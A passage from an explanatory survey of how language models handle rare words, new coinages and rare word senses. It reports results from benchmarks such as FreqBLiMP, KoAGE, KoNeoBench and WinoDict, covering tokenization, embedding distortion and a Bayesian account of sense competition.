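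None of this changed BERT's other layers, so they could already use a good embedding of *washables* but hadn't been getting one. This is good evidence that poor representations cause some of the errors on rare words. It doesn't prove that too few exposures caused those poor representations, because BERTRAM also gets around bad splits such as *un-ic-y-cle*. RoBERTa, a successor trained on about ten times as much text, gained from BERTRAM only on words with fewer than 500 occurrences in Schick and Schütze's corpus, while BERT gained in every frequency band they tried, up to 1,000. More training data seems to have reduced the number of words that needed repair.

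### Grammar with rare words

Most grammar tests use common words, so they can't show whether a model would apply the same rules to unfamiliar ones. To test this, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt a standard test, BLiMP, as *FreqBLiMP*. BLiMP has 67 types of sentence pair, each made up of a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one. For each type, White and Arase generated 1,000 pairs with common nouns, verbs and adjectives (Zipf values of 3.5 to 5.5), 1,000 with rare ones (2.4 to 3.2) and 1,000 with very rare ones (1.2 to 2.2), keeping the grammar of each type the same. The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

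| Model | Common words | Very rare words | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 76.4% | −1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 76.0% | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 73.9% | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 74.5% | −1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 77.7% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 77.5% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 75.7% | −1.6 |

The models assigned steadily lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words, but accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points, even though the very rare words are over a hundred times rarer than the common ones. Model size made no consistent difference. The larger Llama lost slightly less accuracy than the smaller one, while the larger Gemma and Qwen models lost more.

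Some drops were much larger than the average. White and Arase also asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable. Six models lost an average of 17.9 points on sentences like "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself", which is grammatical only if a *bhikkhuni* (a Buddhist nun) is female. The models lost 15.1 and 13.5 points on two sets of passive sentences that depend on knowing which verbs take an object. For example, one can say that splicers weren't *readjusted*, but not that they weren't *flounced*. Accuracy held steady or rose on agreement, where a word's ending usually shows whether it is plural.

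Some of these items are also hard for people. Three native speakers judged a sample of 720 pairs. On the types of pair where the models' accuracy had dropped, 97.7% of the speakers' decisions were correct with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. The speakers made no choice on about a third of the pairs with very rare words, mostly because they did not know a word. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three speakers chose the intended sentence, the drop in the models' accuracy shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points. So obscure or ambiguous sentences explain part of the frequency effect in this test, but not all of it.

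Frequency can also affect subject-verb agreement, because the model has to choose between competing forms. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) tested BERT on verbs such as *combat*, which occurs 102 times as often in the training data as *combats*, partly because it is also a noun. In deliberately meaningless sentences, BERT chose the wrong form 2.2% of the time when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% of the time when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the right one. Accuracy therefore depends on the frequency of the competing form as well as the word's own frequency.

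### Defining rare words

Asking a model to define a word is the most direct test of whether it knows the meaning, and recent models do well on it. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) asked open models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters to define 429 rare English words, such as *pusillanimous* and *recondite*, in one sentence each. Half the words had Zipf values below 2.34, or about one occurrence in 4.6 million words. Before compression, the smallest model, from the Granite family, defined 62% of the words correctly, while Granite models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters defined 84% and 90%. Models above 2 billion parameters scored from 82% to 96%, with little further gain from size.

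The automatic scoring was also strict, because it checked for synonyms from a prepared list and missed correct definitions phrased in other ways. Scores were about 10 points higher on average across all the tests when another language model judged the answers. The larger models could therefore define nearly all of these words. The most capable models today are far larger than 14 billion parameters, so an ordinary vocabulary test would probably show almost no frequency effect for them. However, the words may be unusually easy for their frequency. *Pusillanimous* appears with its meaning in dictionaries and vocabulary lists, unlike many regional or technical words that are just as rare.

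One model, Phi-3.5, even got a higher automatic score on the rare words (94%) than on a control set of 100 common ones (87%). The most likely reason is that common words have more senses, so a correct definition can more easily fail to match the listed synonyms.

Singh and colleagues then compressed the models, as people often do to run them on home computers. Compression stores each parameter less precisely, here with about 2.6 bits instead of 16. In the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, it did the most damage to definitions of rare words. The Granite model with 1 billion parameters lost 43.6% of its correct definitions of rare words and 12.0% of those of common words, though the loss on common words was too small to be statistically reliable. Among the rare words, it lost 57% of its correct definitions in the rarest third of the list and 37% in the least rare third. Six of the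 seven small models that Singh and colleagues could test this way showed the same pattern.

At full precision, the Granite model defined *dirge* as a mournful song. After compression, it answered that *dirge* was not a recognized English word, but still used it in sentences, including "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Most of the models above about 3 billion parameters lost little, but three stopped working almost entirely and a fourth, Phi-4-mini, lost 43% of its rare definitions. A small model can thus define a rare word and a common word correctly but be much more likely to lose the rare definition when compressed, a difference that accuracy at full precision doesn't show.

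### Frequency as a shortcut in inference

Frequency can also mislead a model that has learned all the words. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. For example, "X whispered to Y" implies "X talked to Y", but not the reverse. In WordNet, general verbs like *talk* are about three times as frequent on average as the more specific verbs beneath them. A model could therefore often get the right answer by checking whether the second verb is more common than the first.

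Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, split a test set by whether this shortcut gives the right answer. They scored models by the area under the curve, which is the probability (in percent) that a model rates a randomly chosen valid inference above a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing scores 50. Four models scored 65 to 84 where the shortcut works and 57 to 71 where it fails, a gap of 8 to 14 points. Llama 3 70B scored best overall but had the widest gap, 13.7 points, despite its size.

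Further training on a large set of inferences widened the gap to between 16 and 25 points. The smaller Llama improved from 74.0 to 85.2 on items where the frequency shortcut works, but only from 61.7 to 62.5 where it fails. Most of its improvement could have come from relying more on frequency. The models were not using frequency alone, since that would have put them far below 50 on the items where the shortcut fails. Those items may also be harder because inferences toward a rarer verb are less typical. Still, a test in which the right answer is usually the more common word will overstate how well a model understands either word.

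### How frequency distorts embeddings

Researchers often study word meaning through contextual embeddings, because an accuracy score doesn't show which sense a model has given a word. They usually compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Frequency affects these angles even when the meaning stays the same.

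Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, tested how much BERT's embedding of a word reflects the sentence around it. They put 500 words into the same 30 artificial sentences, then trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the word's embedding. The classifier was wrong 4.5% of the time for words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences in BERT's training data and less than 0.07% of the time for words with more than 100,000. BERT's embeddings of rare words therefore seem to contain less information about context.

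A second classifier had to identify a word from its embedding after seeing one example of each of 1,000 words. It did better on rare words, with an error rate of 3% for words with 100 to 1,000 occurrences and 40% for words with more than 10 million. A common word's embedding varies so much with context that it can be hard to tell which word it belongs to. This variation is partly due to common words having more senses.

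In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared BERT's embeddings of the same word in two sentences, using about 5,400 sentence pairs that experts had labeled by whether the word had the same sense in both. For example, *avoid* has the same sense in "I try to avoid the company of gamblers" and "We avoided the ball", while *carry* has different senses in "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". The cosine between the two embeddings was lower for more frequent words, whether or not the senses matched. This held after they controlled for the number of senses in WordNet, part of speech and differences in word form. They then classified a pair as having the same sense if its cosine was above about 0.8, the cutoff that worked best on their training examples. Among the tenth of pairs with the most frequent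 words, experts had labeled 54% as having the same sense, but the cutoff classified only 25% that way.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how widely a word's uses spread in embedding space. For each of about 39,600 words, they embedded ten uses and found the smallest ball containing them all. More frequent words tended to have larger balls (the correlation with log frequency was 0.62). For a ball of radius $r$ centered at distance $d$ from the origin, the widest possible angle between two uses is $2\arcsin(r/d)$, so their cosine can fall as low as $1 - 2(r/d)^2$. If $r$ is one fifth of $d$, any two uses have a cosine of at least 0.92 and pass the cutoff. If $r$ is two fifths of $d$, the cosine can drop to 0.68, and two uses with the same meaning can fail. How often this happens depends on where in the ball the uses lie, which $r$ and $d$ don't determine.

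This matters for measuring sense share, which NewTerm's frequency bands don't capture. To estimate how often *ice* means blocking a charging space, a researcher might embed each occurrence of the word and group those with similar embeddings. With the same similarity cutoff for every word, ordinary uses of a very common word will split into several apparent senses. Two real senses of a rare word may merge into one, because its embeddings vary less with context. The error would be easy to miss because common words do tend to have more senses.

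Zhou and colleagues also tried a simple correction, adding frequency to a formula that predicted human similarity ratings from the cosine, but the share of the variation it explained rose only from 44.3% to 44.6%. It is probably safer to set the cutoff separately for each word, using occurrences that people have labeled by sense. The labeling takes the most work for a new sense of a common word, because if the new sense makes up 0.2% of the word's occurrences, a labeler would have to read about 500 of them to find each example.

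## Why models fail on rare and unseen words

BERTRAM improved BERT's answers about rare words just by giving it better embeddings for them. So part of the trouble with rare words starts in the first few layers, where the model has to build a word's meaning from the pieces the word is split into, before the model has done much with the rest of the sentence.

### Rebuilding a word from its fragments

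Most models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighboring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text. Rare words therefore stay in fragments, which may not match the word's meaningful parts. *Unhappiness*, for example, may become *un*, *h* and *appiness*.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether models recombine the fragments of split words. They ran Llama 2 7B on ordinary text, took its internal vector at the last fragment of each split word, and inserted that vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the complete word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the complete word, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest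 that the model may have nothing stored for them. The test shows only whether a vector identifies a word, and a model could presumably repeat a word without knowing what it means.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied cases where a model fails to rebuild a word from its pieces. They split words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, then compared the model's vector for each split word with its vector for the intact one. When *advanced* is split into *ad* + *vanced*, the model predicts nearly the same next words as it does after the intact word. When the split is *advance* + *d*, it predicts *raft* and *iet*, as if the *d* had begun a new word such as *draft* or *diet*. Among the fifth of splits whose vectors were most similar to the original, the model's top prediction for the next token matched the one after the intact word 78% of the time. Among the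 least similar fifth, it matched 24% of the time.

Each layer of a model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Busigin and Pinter found that a model needs both to rebuild a word from its fragments. The model rebuilt *poor* well from *po* + *or* (a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the intact word) but rebuilt *error* badly from *err* + *or* (0.48). When the researchers copied the second layer's attention output from the run on *poor* into the run on *error*, the final vector moved toward *poor*. Over 6,409 such pairs, this copy closed 53% of the gap on average. For pairs that share their first fragment, such as *folder* and *food*, copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the feed-forward output closed 53% of the gap. So attention carries information about the earlier fragment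 to the last one, and the feed-forward part combines the two. Twelve models from eight families worked this way and completed most of the process in the first third of their layers.

Fragments are ambiguous while a model is rebuilding a word from them. According to *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), models tend to rebuild the beginning of a word before the whole word, and the same fragment can belong to several words, as *the* does in *they* and *either*.

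All of Busigin and Pinter's words also exist as single tokens, so the model had already learned each whole word and only had to recover it from its fragments. A truly rare word may have no learned whole-word form to recover. What happens then depends on how the feed-forward step works. Kaplan and colleagues think it retrieves stored words, in which case an unseen word would retrieve nothing, or a similar word. Busigin and Pinter think the model computes the result continuously from the fragments, so an unseen word would get its own vector. They found that the match with the intact word improved smoothly as they scaled the feed-forward output up from zero to its normal strength. That doesn't settle the matter, since a retrieved vector would also have a gradual effect if added gradually.

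The process also works on some misspelled words. When Kaplan and colleagues added a typo to each word, the model still matched about 40% of them to the original. This helps with typos but probably hurts with newly coined words. In NewTerm, ChatGPT seemed to mistake some new words for misspellings.

### A blend read in the wrong place

The source words of a blend are especially hard to recover because some of their letters are missing. The Korean *hokangseu*, a holiday spent at a hotel, joins *hotel* and *bakangseu* (from the French *vacances*) and drops part of each. *Will it Unblend?* (2020) found that BERT handled blends differently from compounds, mostly because of the missing characters, and that tokenizers generally did not split blends at the boundary between the two source words.

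In *KoNeoBench*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to name the source words of 396 Korean blends and abbreviations. One was *helseudak*, which joins *hel* (the English *hell*) with *Koseudak*, the Korean name of the Kosdaq stock market, and drops the *Ko*. GPT-5.4 answered *health* and *doctor*. *Helseu* is also an established Korean word borrowed from the English *health*, and the Korean word for *doctor* begins with *dak*.

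The prompt contained the word and nothing about its meaning. If GPT-5.4 had never learned *helseudak* as a whole, it could only go by the spelling, which suggests a split after the familiar *helseu* rather than one syllable earlier. A Korean speaker who had never seen the word might well make the same guess. A sentence about falling share prices in the prompt would have ruled that reading out.

Lee and colleagues scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of the true source words a model recovered with the share of its answers that were right. A word counted only if it was in the correct position. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 49.96 out of 100, and the average was 26.87. On a sample of 50 words, GPT-5.4 scored 51.0, ten linguistics students scored 63.4, and ten other native speakers scored 50.2. Lee and colleagues conclude that models are still far from native speakers' understanding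 of new words, which looks too strong for the best model given these scores.

### Words seen rarely and words never seen

A model can fail on a word because its training data contained few examples of it or none. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a date for each word and a knowledge cutoff for each model. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 Korean neologisms with the year of their first known use. They tested 21 models, with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026, on the words that appeared in 2020 or later. They included only new forms and phrases because new senses of old words are hard to date.

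The models were asked to define each word in one sentence, or to write "don't know" instead of guessing. They saw either the word alone or the word with one example of its use. Another language model compared each answer with a reference definition, and the table gives the percentage it judged exact. "Older" words appeared before the model's cutoff and "newer" words after it.

| Model (cutoff) | Older, word alone | Newer, word alone | Older, one example | Newer, one example |
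|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (October 2023) | 22.1 | 7.1 | 45.2 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 (September 2024) | 51.2 | 21.2 | 70.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (January 2025) | 64.9 | 25.8 | 71.9 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (January 2026) | 40.8 | 11.2 | 62.2 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol (February 2026) | 57.5 | 19.5 | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Average of 13 proprietary models | 34.7 | 11.1 | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| Average of 8 open models | 11.1 | 1.1 | 31.4 | 15.3 |

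Each model was tested on a different set of newer words, and the sets for recent models are small. GPT-5.6 sol had only 82 words to define from the word alone, so its 19.5% result could be off by about 8 points either way.

The proprietary models defined 11.1% of the words newer than their stated training cutoff, and they seem to have done so mostly by working out the meaning from the parts. They defined 19.5% of the newer words whose form makes the meaning clear, 4.8% of those whose form makes it partly clear, and 1.9% of the opaque ones. This suggests that little of the 11.1% comes from training data that ran past the cutoff.

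A model has only slightly more information about a word it has probably seen a few times than about one it has never seen. Kim and colleagues analyzed five models and found that each defined between 13% and 30% of the words that first appeared in the year of its cutoff. They call this a striking regularity, but the lower limit depends on which models they chose. Across all 12 models with a published cutoff, the range was 0.5% to 30.0%, and three models scored below 3%.

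Gemini 3 Flash's 30.0% mostly measures its accuracy on words it had never seen, because its training data ended in January 2025 and nearly all the new words of 2025 appeared after that. GPT-5 is a better test because its training data covers about three quarters of 2024. It defined 51.2% of all the older words, 29.9% of those from 2024 and 21.2% of the newer ones. GPT-4o's scores fell in the same way, from 22.1% to 12.6% to 7.1%. For both models, accuracy on words from the last months of the training data was closer to accuracy on unseen words than to accuracy on established ones.

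Models define older words more accurately than newer ones, even when both predate the training cutoff. GPT-5.6 sol, whose cutoff was in 2026, defined 71% of the words that Korean lexicographers had recorded in 2020 but only 41% of those from 2024. In Kim and colleagues' own collection of 12.8 million documents, the median word appeared in 6 documents if it was up to a year old at the model's cutoff and in 14 if it was at least five years old. In a statistical model that included both mentions and age, accuracy rose by 5.5 points for each log-unit of mentions and by 3.5 points for each additional year of age. The collection only approximates the models' training data, so part of the link with age may come from mentions it missed. Older words have also had more time to be explained in glossaries and articles, and one explanation probably helps a model as much as many passing uses.

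### Guessing or declining

A model can also answer "don't know" when it doesn't recognize a word. KoAGE counts that answer as wrong, so a model that gives it scores no better than one that makes up a definition, and may score worse. EXAONE 4.0, a Korean model with 32 billion parameters, defined only 1.2% of the older words from the form alone, while the earlier EXAONE 3.5, with a quarter of the parameters, defined 18.4%. With an example sentence, the two were much closer, at 29.2% and 37.3%. The larger model is unlikely to have learned almost no new words. The two models scored almost equally on KoNeoBench (6.07 and 6.17 out of 10), which required a definition every time. EXAONE 4.0 probably answered "don't know" more often on KoAGE.

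KoNeoBench has the opposite bias, because it rewards fluent guesses. Two of its ten points are for matching the reference definition's attitude, such as mockery or praise, and three are for being concise, avoiding circularity and following dictionary style. A model can earn the attitude points on a neutral word just by writing a neutral definition. A well-written definition can therefore get half marks even if its meaning is entirely wrong, which makes the average of 5.93 without examples weaker evidence of understanding than it appears.

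### What one example adds

Giving the proprietary models one example sentence raised their average in KoAGE by 17 points for older words and 20 points for newer ones. The gains are approximate, since only 1,819 of the 2,504 words had a suitable example sentence. The automatic judge was also less reliable on definitions written with an example, agreeing with a human rater on 72% of them, compared with 91% of those written from the word alone.

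The comparison is clearer for words that a proprietary model had failed to define from the word alone. Given one example, the models exactly defined 39.8% of these words that predated the cutoff and 25.8% of the newer ones. The example may have helped more with older words because the model had partly learned some of them and could recall their meanings from a sentence. The newer words might also name newer things that are harder to describe.

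Example sentences helped most when a word's spelling gave the fewest clues to its meaning. Proprietary models correctly defined 28.0% of older blends from the word alone and 50.6% with an example sentence. For phrases made of several nouns, whose parts usually supply the meaning, accuracy rose only from 39.3% to 53.4%. In KoNeoBench, an example raised the average definition score from 5.93 to 7.18, and most of the gain was in meaning. Style barely changed because the models could already write definitions that looked like dictionary entries.

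Models look much better on KoAGE's cloze test, which asks them to choose the right word out of four. Proprietary models were right for 91.1% of older words and 83.3% of newer ones, and they were right 85.9% of the time even on words they couldn't define. But Kim and colleagues removed every wrong option that also fitted the gap, so a model could often succeed by elimination. In KoNeoBench, which included a plausible wrong option in every question, GPT-5.4 scored 66.2%.

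Kim and colleagues also let three models search the web to see how much the extra information would help. The table shows the percentage of exact definitions for the 46 words that were newer than all three models' cutoffs.

| Model | Word alone | One example | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 22 | 41 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 41 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15 | 17 | 52 |

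Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite hardly improved when given an example sentence, though its partly correct answers rose from 7% to 26%. Models evidently differ in how well they infer a word's meaning from one sentence, independently of how many new words they get right without one.

### Does an old analysis get in the way?

Kim and colleagues also asked models how speakers had formed a new word, with options including compounding, adding an affix, blending and abbreviation. The proprietary models answered once from the word alone and once with the correct definition. The definition raised accuracy by only 3.3 points on older words (from 53.9% to 57.2%) but by 10.8 points on newer ones (from 48.5% to 59.3%). With the definition, the models did better on the newer words, which they had never seen, than on the older ones.

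Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a model already has an analysis of a familiar word, and that the correct definition does not replace it. If so, the rare-word failure would come from retained wrong knowledge as well as missing knowledge.

Kim and colleagues checked whether the newer words included more of the types that a definition helps with more, such as blends. Reweighting the newer words to match the mix of older ones only reduced their lead from 2.1 to 1.6 points, so the mix explains little. The averaging may explain more, because each model counts equally even though GPT-3.5 Turbo had 838 newer words to analyze and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had 45. Solar Pro 4, a Korean model, gained 34.6 points on 52 words, and without it the average gain on newer words would be 8.8 points. When the researchers pooled all the answers, the definition turned 14.3% of them from wrong to right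 for newer words and 11.5% for words at least three years old, a much smaller difference than the one between the headline gains.

Kim and colleagues' best evidence is a comparison within the older words. Giving a model the definition raised its accuracy by 5.3 points on words it had failed to define and by 0.2 points on words it had defined correctly. They say their interpretation predicts this pattern, but missing knowledge would produce it too, because a model that already knows a word should gain no accuracy from its definition.

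That leaves a gap, because 5.3 is only half of 10.8 and the models could define almost none of the newer words. Some half-learned words may come with a wrong analysis, and others may have no clear right answer. When Kim and colleagues gave four models the source words along with the definition, three of the strongest corrected only 20% to 31% of the older words they had still got wrong. The remaining errors were concentrated on two distinctions, compounding versus adding an affix and blending versus abbreviation, and human annotators disagreed about those too. The models may have stored a wrong analysis of some words, but the data doesn't require that explanation for most of them.

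### Invented words with definitions

Researchers can never be certain that a model hasn't already seen a real neologism. They can avoid this problem by inventing words, as Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2023) did in *WINODICT*. They started from sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", in which the reader has to decide who *they* are. They then replaced the word that determines the answer with an invented one and defined it. Here, *feared* became *plested*, with *to plest* defined as to be scared of something or want to avoid it, so *they* are the councilmen. If the word is instead *sparned*, meaning publicly supported, *they* are the demonstrators.

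Eisenschlos and colleagues tested the models by putting each candidate in place of *they* and checking which version led the model to assign a higher probability to the rest of the sentence and the definition after it. The table shows the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, when given five worked examples. The sentences come from two older tests, Winograd and the harder WinoGrande. Random guessing would score 50%.

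| Deciding word | Help given | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Original | Definition | 93.8% | 84.4% |
| Invented | None | 52.0% | 51.9% |
| Invented | Definition | 78.6% | 68.5% |
| Invented | Synonym | 88.4% | 78.2% |
| Familiar word with a new meaning | Definition | 75.6% | 60.4% |

Without the definition, PaLM was guessing, which confirms that the sentence alone didn't reveal the answer. The definition recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on Winograd and about half on WinoGrande. Given the invented words and their definitions, ten volunteers, not necessarily native English speakers, scored 91.7% on Winograd and 83.3% on WinoGrande.

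PaLM did about ten points better when the prompt gave a synonym for the invented word than when it gave a definition. With a synonym, PaLM could treat the invented word as another name for a word it already knew, whereas a definition required it to put a meaning together. Longer definitions were also harder. The number of tokens in the invented word made no clear difference, so splitting a word into several tokens did little harm once the prompt supplied its meaning.

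Eisenschlos and colleagues tested PaLM and GPT-3, which are now old, and later models use definitions much better. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) tested GPT-4o on ten invented phrases, such as *to wink at Pringles*, meaning to let everyone leave early for a social hour. Given a definition and one example, GPT-4o correctly interpreted all ten in new sentences, including "I'm so stressed, I need to wink at a lot more than Pringles." Ten phrases made of common words are an easy test, but the result fits the stronger models' scores on NewTerm when given definitions.

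Most failures on rare and unseen words therefore come from missing knowledge. The tokenizer cuts a word into the same fragments whether or not the prompt explains it, so if fragmentation were the main obstacle, explanations would help much less than they do. Fragments mislead the model when it has no better information, as with *helseudak*, because they suggest a plausible wrong answer. Supplying information only partly solves the problem. With one example, about two-thirds of KoAGE's newer words still lacked an exact definition, and even with web search, no model gave an exact definition for nine of the 46 words that were new to all three.

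## Why a common word's established sense wins over a new one

A model that misreads *helseudak* probably has little or no information about the word, but one that misreads *doctor* has probably seen the word hundreds of thousands of times, nearly always about physicians. It may have seen too few examples of the fatal sense, as with a new coinage. But the established sense might also compete with the new one. If it does, a model that has seen the new senses of two words equally often should do worse on the more common word.

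### The odds against a rare sense

A simple calculation illustrates how the competition could work. Imagine an ideal reader who knows the share of each of a word's senses and how likely any context is with each sense. Bayes' rule tells this reader how to combine the two:

$$\frac{P(\text{new}\mid\text{context})}{P(\text{old}\mid\text{context})}=\frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{old})}\times\frac{P(\text{context}\mid\text{new})}{P(\text{context}\mid\text{old})}$$

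The ratio of $P(\text{new})$ to $P(\text{old})$ compares how often the word is used in each sense. The last ratio measures how much more likely the surrounding words are if the word has its new sense than if it has its old one.

Suppose the reader has seen a word 1,000,000 times, 1,000 of them in the new sense. Before the reader looks at the context, the odds against the new sense are 999 to 1. If the context favors the new sense by 100 to 1, the odds are still about 10 to 1 against it, and its probability is about 9%. If the context favors it by 1,000 to 1, its probability is about 50%. A rare word that the reader has seen 1,000 times, always in the same sense, has no competing sense.

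The table gives the probability of the new sense for words of different frequencies. In every column, the reader has seen the new sense 1,000 times.

| Context favors the new sense by | Word seen 1,000 times | 10,000 times | 100,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (no help) | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 to 1 | 100% | 91.7% | 50.3% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 100% | 99.1% | 91.0% | 50.0% |
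| 10,000 to 1 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.9% |

Likelihood ratios of 100 to 1 are not unusual. If *charger* appeared in one in 20 sentences that use *ice* to mean blocking a charging space, and in one in 2,000 that use it to mean frozen water, then seeing *charger* would favor the new sense by 100 to 1. Further clues multiply the ratio only as far as they are independent. *Parking* adds less once the reader has seen *charger*, because the two words tend to occur together.

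When the odds favor the old sense 10 to 1, the ideal reader does best to choose it, because it is correct in ten of every eleven sentences with clues of that strength. But a benchmark of new senses consists almost entirely of the remaining sentences, where the new sense is correct. NewTerm's questions about *doctor* concern the fatal sense, so a model with well-calibrated expectations about English would do badly on them unless they gave strong clues.

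This calculation illustrates the competition between senses but does not describe the network, which doesn't contain a list of senses with counts. But training pushes a model's predictions toward the frequencies in its training text, which should give it a similar preference for common senses. The calculation also overstates the new sense's chances, because the ideal reader knows exactly which contexts go with that sense, while a model has to learn them from 1,000 examples. If the word is a single token, all million occurrences adjust the same stored embedding.

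### Senses missing from the training data

If a word gained a sense after a model's knowledge cutoff, the share of that sense in the training data is zero. The formula then gives the sense a probability of zero however strong the context is, because zero times any ratio is zero. Human readers, by contrast, allow for a word being used in a way they haven't met before and try to work out what the writer meant.

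Context only has to point to a rare sense that the model has learned, but it has to supply the meaning of a sense the model hasn't learned. "Two pickups had iced the only charger" supplies a good deal of the meaning, since the reader can infer that the pickups made the charger unusable. "He got iced again" supplies almost none, and a model that had learned the charging sense, even as a rare one, would have a big advantage in understanding it.

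A word's old sense can help or hinder a reader who is guessing at a new one. Many new senses extend an old one, so a reader who knows what surfing is on water can partly guess what *surfing* the web means. But the medical sense of *doctor* will lead a reader away from the idea of a fatal injury.

It's often hard to tell which of the two problems a model has. One possible test is a question that names the topic but not the meaning, such as "What does *ice* mean among owners of electric cars?" A model that has learned the sense should answer correctly even if it misses the sense in ordinary sentences. A model could also guess correctly, so asking the same question about an invented sense would be a useful comparison.

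### Finding rare senses in BERT and GPT-2

If sense share matters, models should represent a word's minor senses less well than its dominant one. Gessler and Schneider (2021) tested this in *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* on seven models from the time of BERT and GPT-2. They took one use of a word, such as *pull* in "pull off another million before lunch", and ranked the word's other uses in a sense-labeled corpus by the cosine similarity of their contextual embeddings to that of the first use. A good model should rank uses with the same sense highest.

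The sense of *pull* that means roughly "succeed in doing" made up 5 of the word's 78 occurrences in the corpus. BERT ranked those five 3rd, 4th, 5th, 6th and 41st. Its top two results were about pulling staff off the phones and pulling in wealth.

The score is the average proportion of correct results in the top 1, the top 2 and so on up to the top 50. A sense counts as rare if its share is below 25%. The table gives scores for nouns and verbs, along with those of a random ranking and a perfect one.

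| | Words under 500 occurrences: rare senses | Words under 500: common senses | Words over 500: rare senses | Words over 500: common senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 11.6 | 62.4 | 9.6 | 76.1 |
| GPT-2 | 18.3 | 69.6 | 33.5 | 82.7 |
| RoBERTa | 32.9 | 78.4 | 45.2 | 88.4 |
| BERT | 41.6 | 81.9 | 48.5 | 88.5 |
| Perfect ranking | 82.0 | 93.9 | 100 | 100 |

Most of the large gap between rare and common senses comes from the scoring method. If 80% of a word's uses have the same sense, a random ranking is right 80% of the time for that sense. A fairer measure is how much of the distance from the random score to a perfect score each model covered. For words with fewer than 500 occurrences, BERT covered 43% of that distance on rare senses and 62% on common ones, compared with 43% and 52% for words with more than 500. GPT-2 covered 10% and 23% for the less frequent words, and 27% and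 28% for the more frequent ones.

So models did represent rare senses less well, but the effect was much smaller than it appears from the raw scores. BERT's figure was 43% in both frequency bands, as one would expect if a sense's share matters and the word's own frequency doesn't. However, both share and frequency were measured in the labeled corpus, not in BERT's training data.

RoBERTa shares BERT's design and was trained on far more text, but it did worse on rare senses. Further training on a few thousand labeled words closed much of the gap, which suggests that RoBERTa had learned something about these senses that the cosine did not detect. The same training did not help GPT-2. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its embedding of *pull* cannot reflect the *off* that comes after it, which probably accounts for some of its low scores.

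These senses are also not very rare. Gessler and Schneider excluded senses with fewer than five occurrences in the corpus they searched, and a share of 10% or 20% is far above 0.1%.

### *May* and *must*

A more direct test is to see which sense a model defaults to when the context leaves the meaning ambiguous. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) tested this with *may* and *must* in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*. "Alex must be at school" can mean that Alex is obliged to be there or that the speaker has concluded he is there. Likewise, *may* can express permission or possibility.

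Earlier corpus studies found that in mostly written American English, *may* expresses possibility 83% of the time and *must* expresses obligation or something similar 84% of the time. A model that preferred the same kind of meaning for both words, whether conclusions and possibilities or rules, would therefore be right about the dominant sense of only one of them.

For each sense, Başar and colleagues averaged the model's embeddings of the word over many labeled examples. They then assigned each new example to the sense with the closer average. They did this with single sentences from film subtitles and the European Parliament, and with 160 sentences that psychologists had written, each with a preceding sentence to make the meaning clear. The table gives the percentage classified correctly.

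| Sense | Share in written English | GPT-2, no context | GPT-2, clear context | Pythia, no context | Pythia, clear context | RoBERTa, no context | RoBERTa, clear context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *may*: possibility | 83% | 99 | 95 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| *may*: permission | 17% | 26 | 97 | 27 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| *must*: obligation | 84% | 99 | 97 | 98 | 93 | 95 | 93 |
| *must*: conclusion | 16% | 8 | 97 | 19 | 93 | 87 | 95 |

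Without context, GPT-2 and the larger Pythia model (6.9 billion parameters) assigned almost every example to the dominant sense. The result for *must* is especially convincing because more of its test sentences expressed conclusions (637) than obligations (417), and obligation is the dominant sense. With a clear context, both models got at least 90% right on every sense. These results match the odds calculation, which predicts that the dominant sense wins unless there is strong evidence against it.

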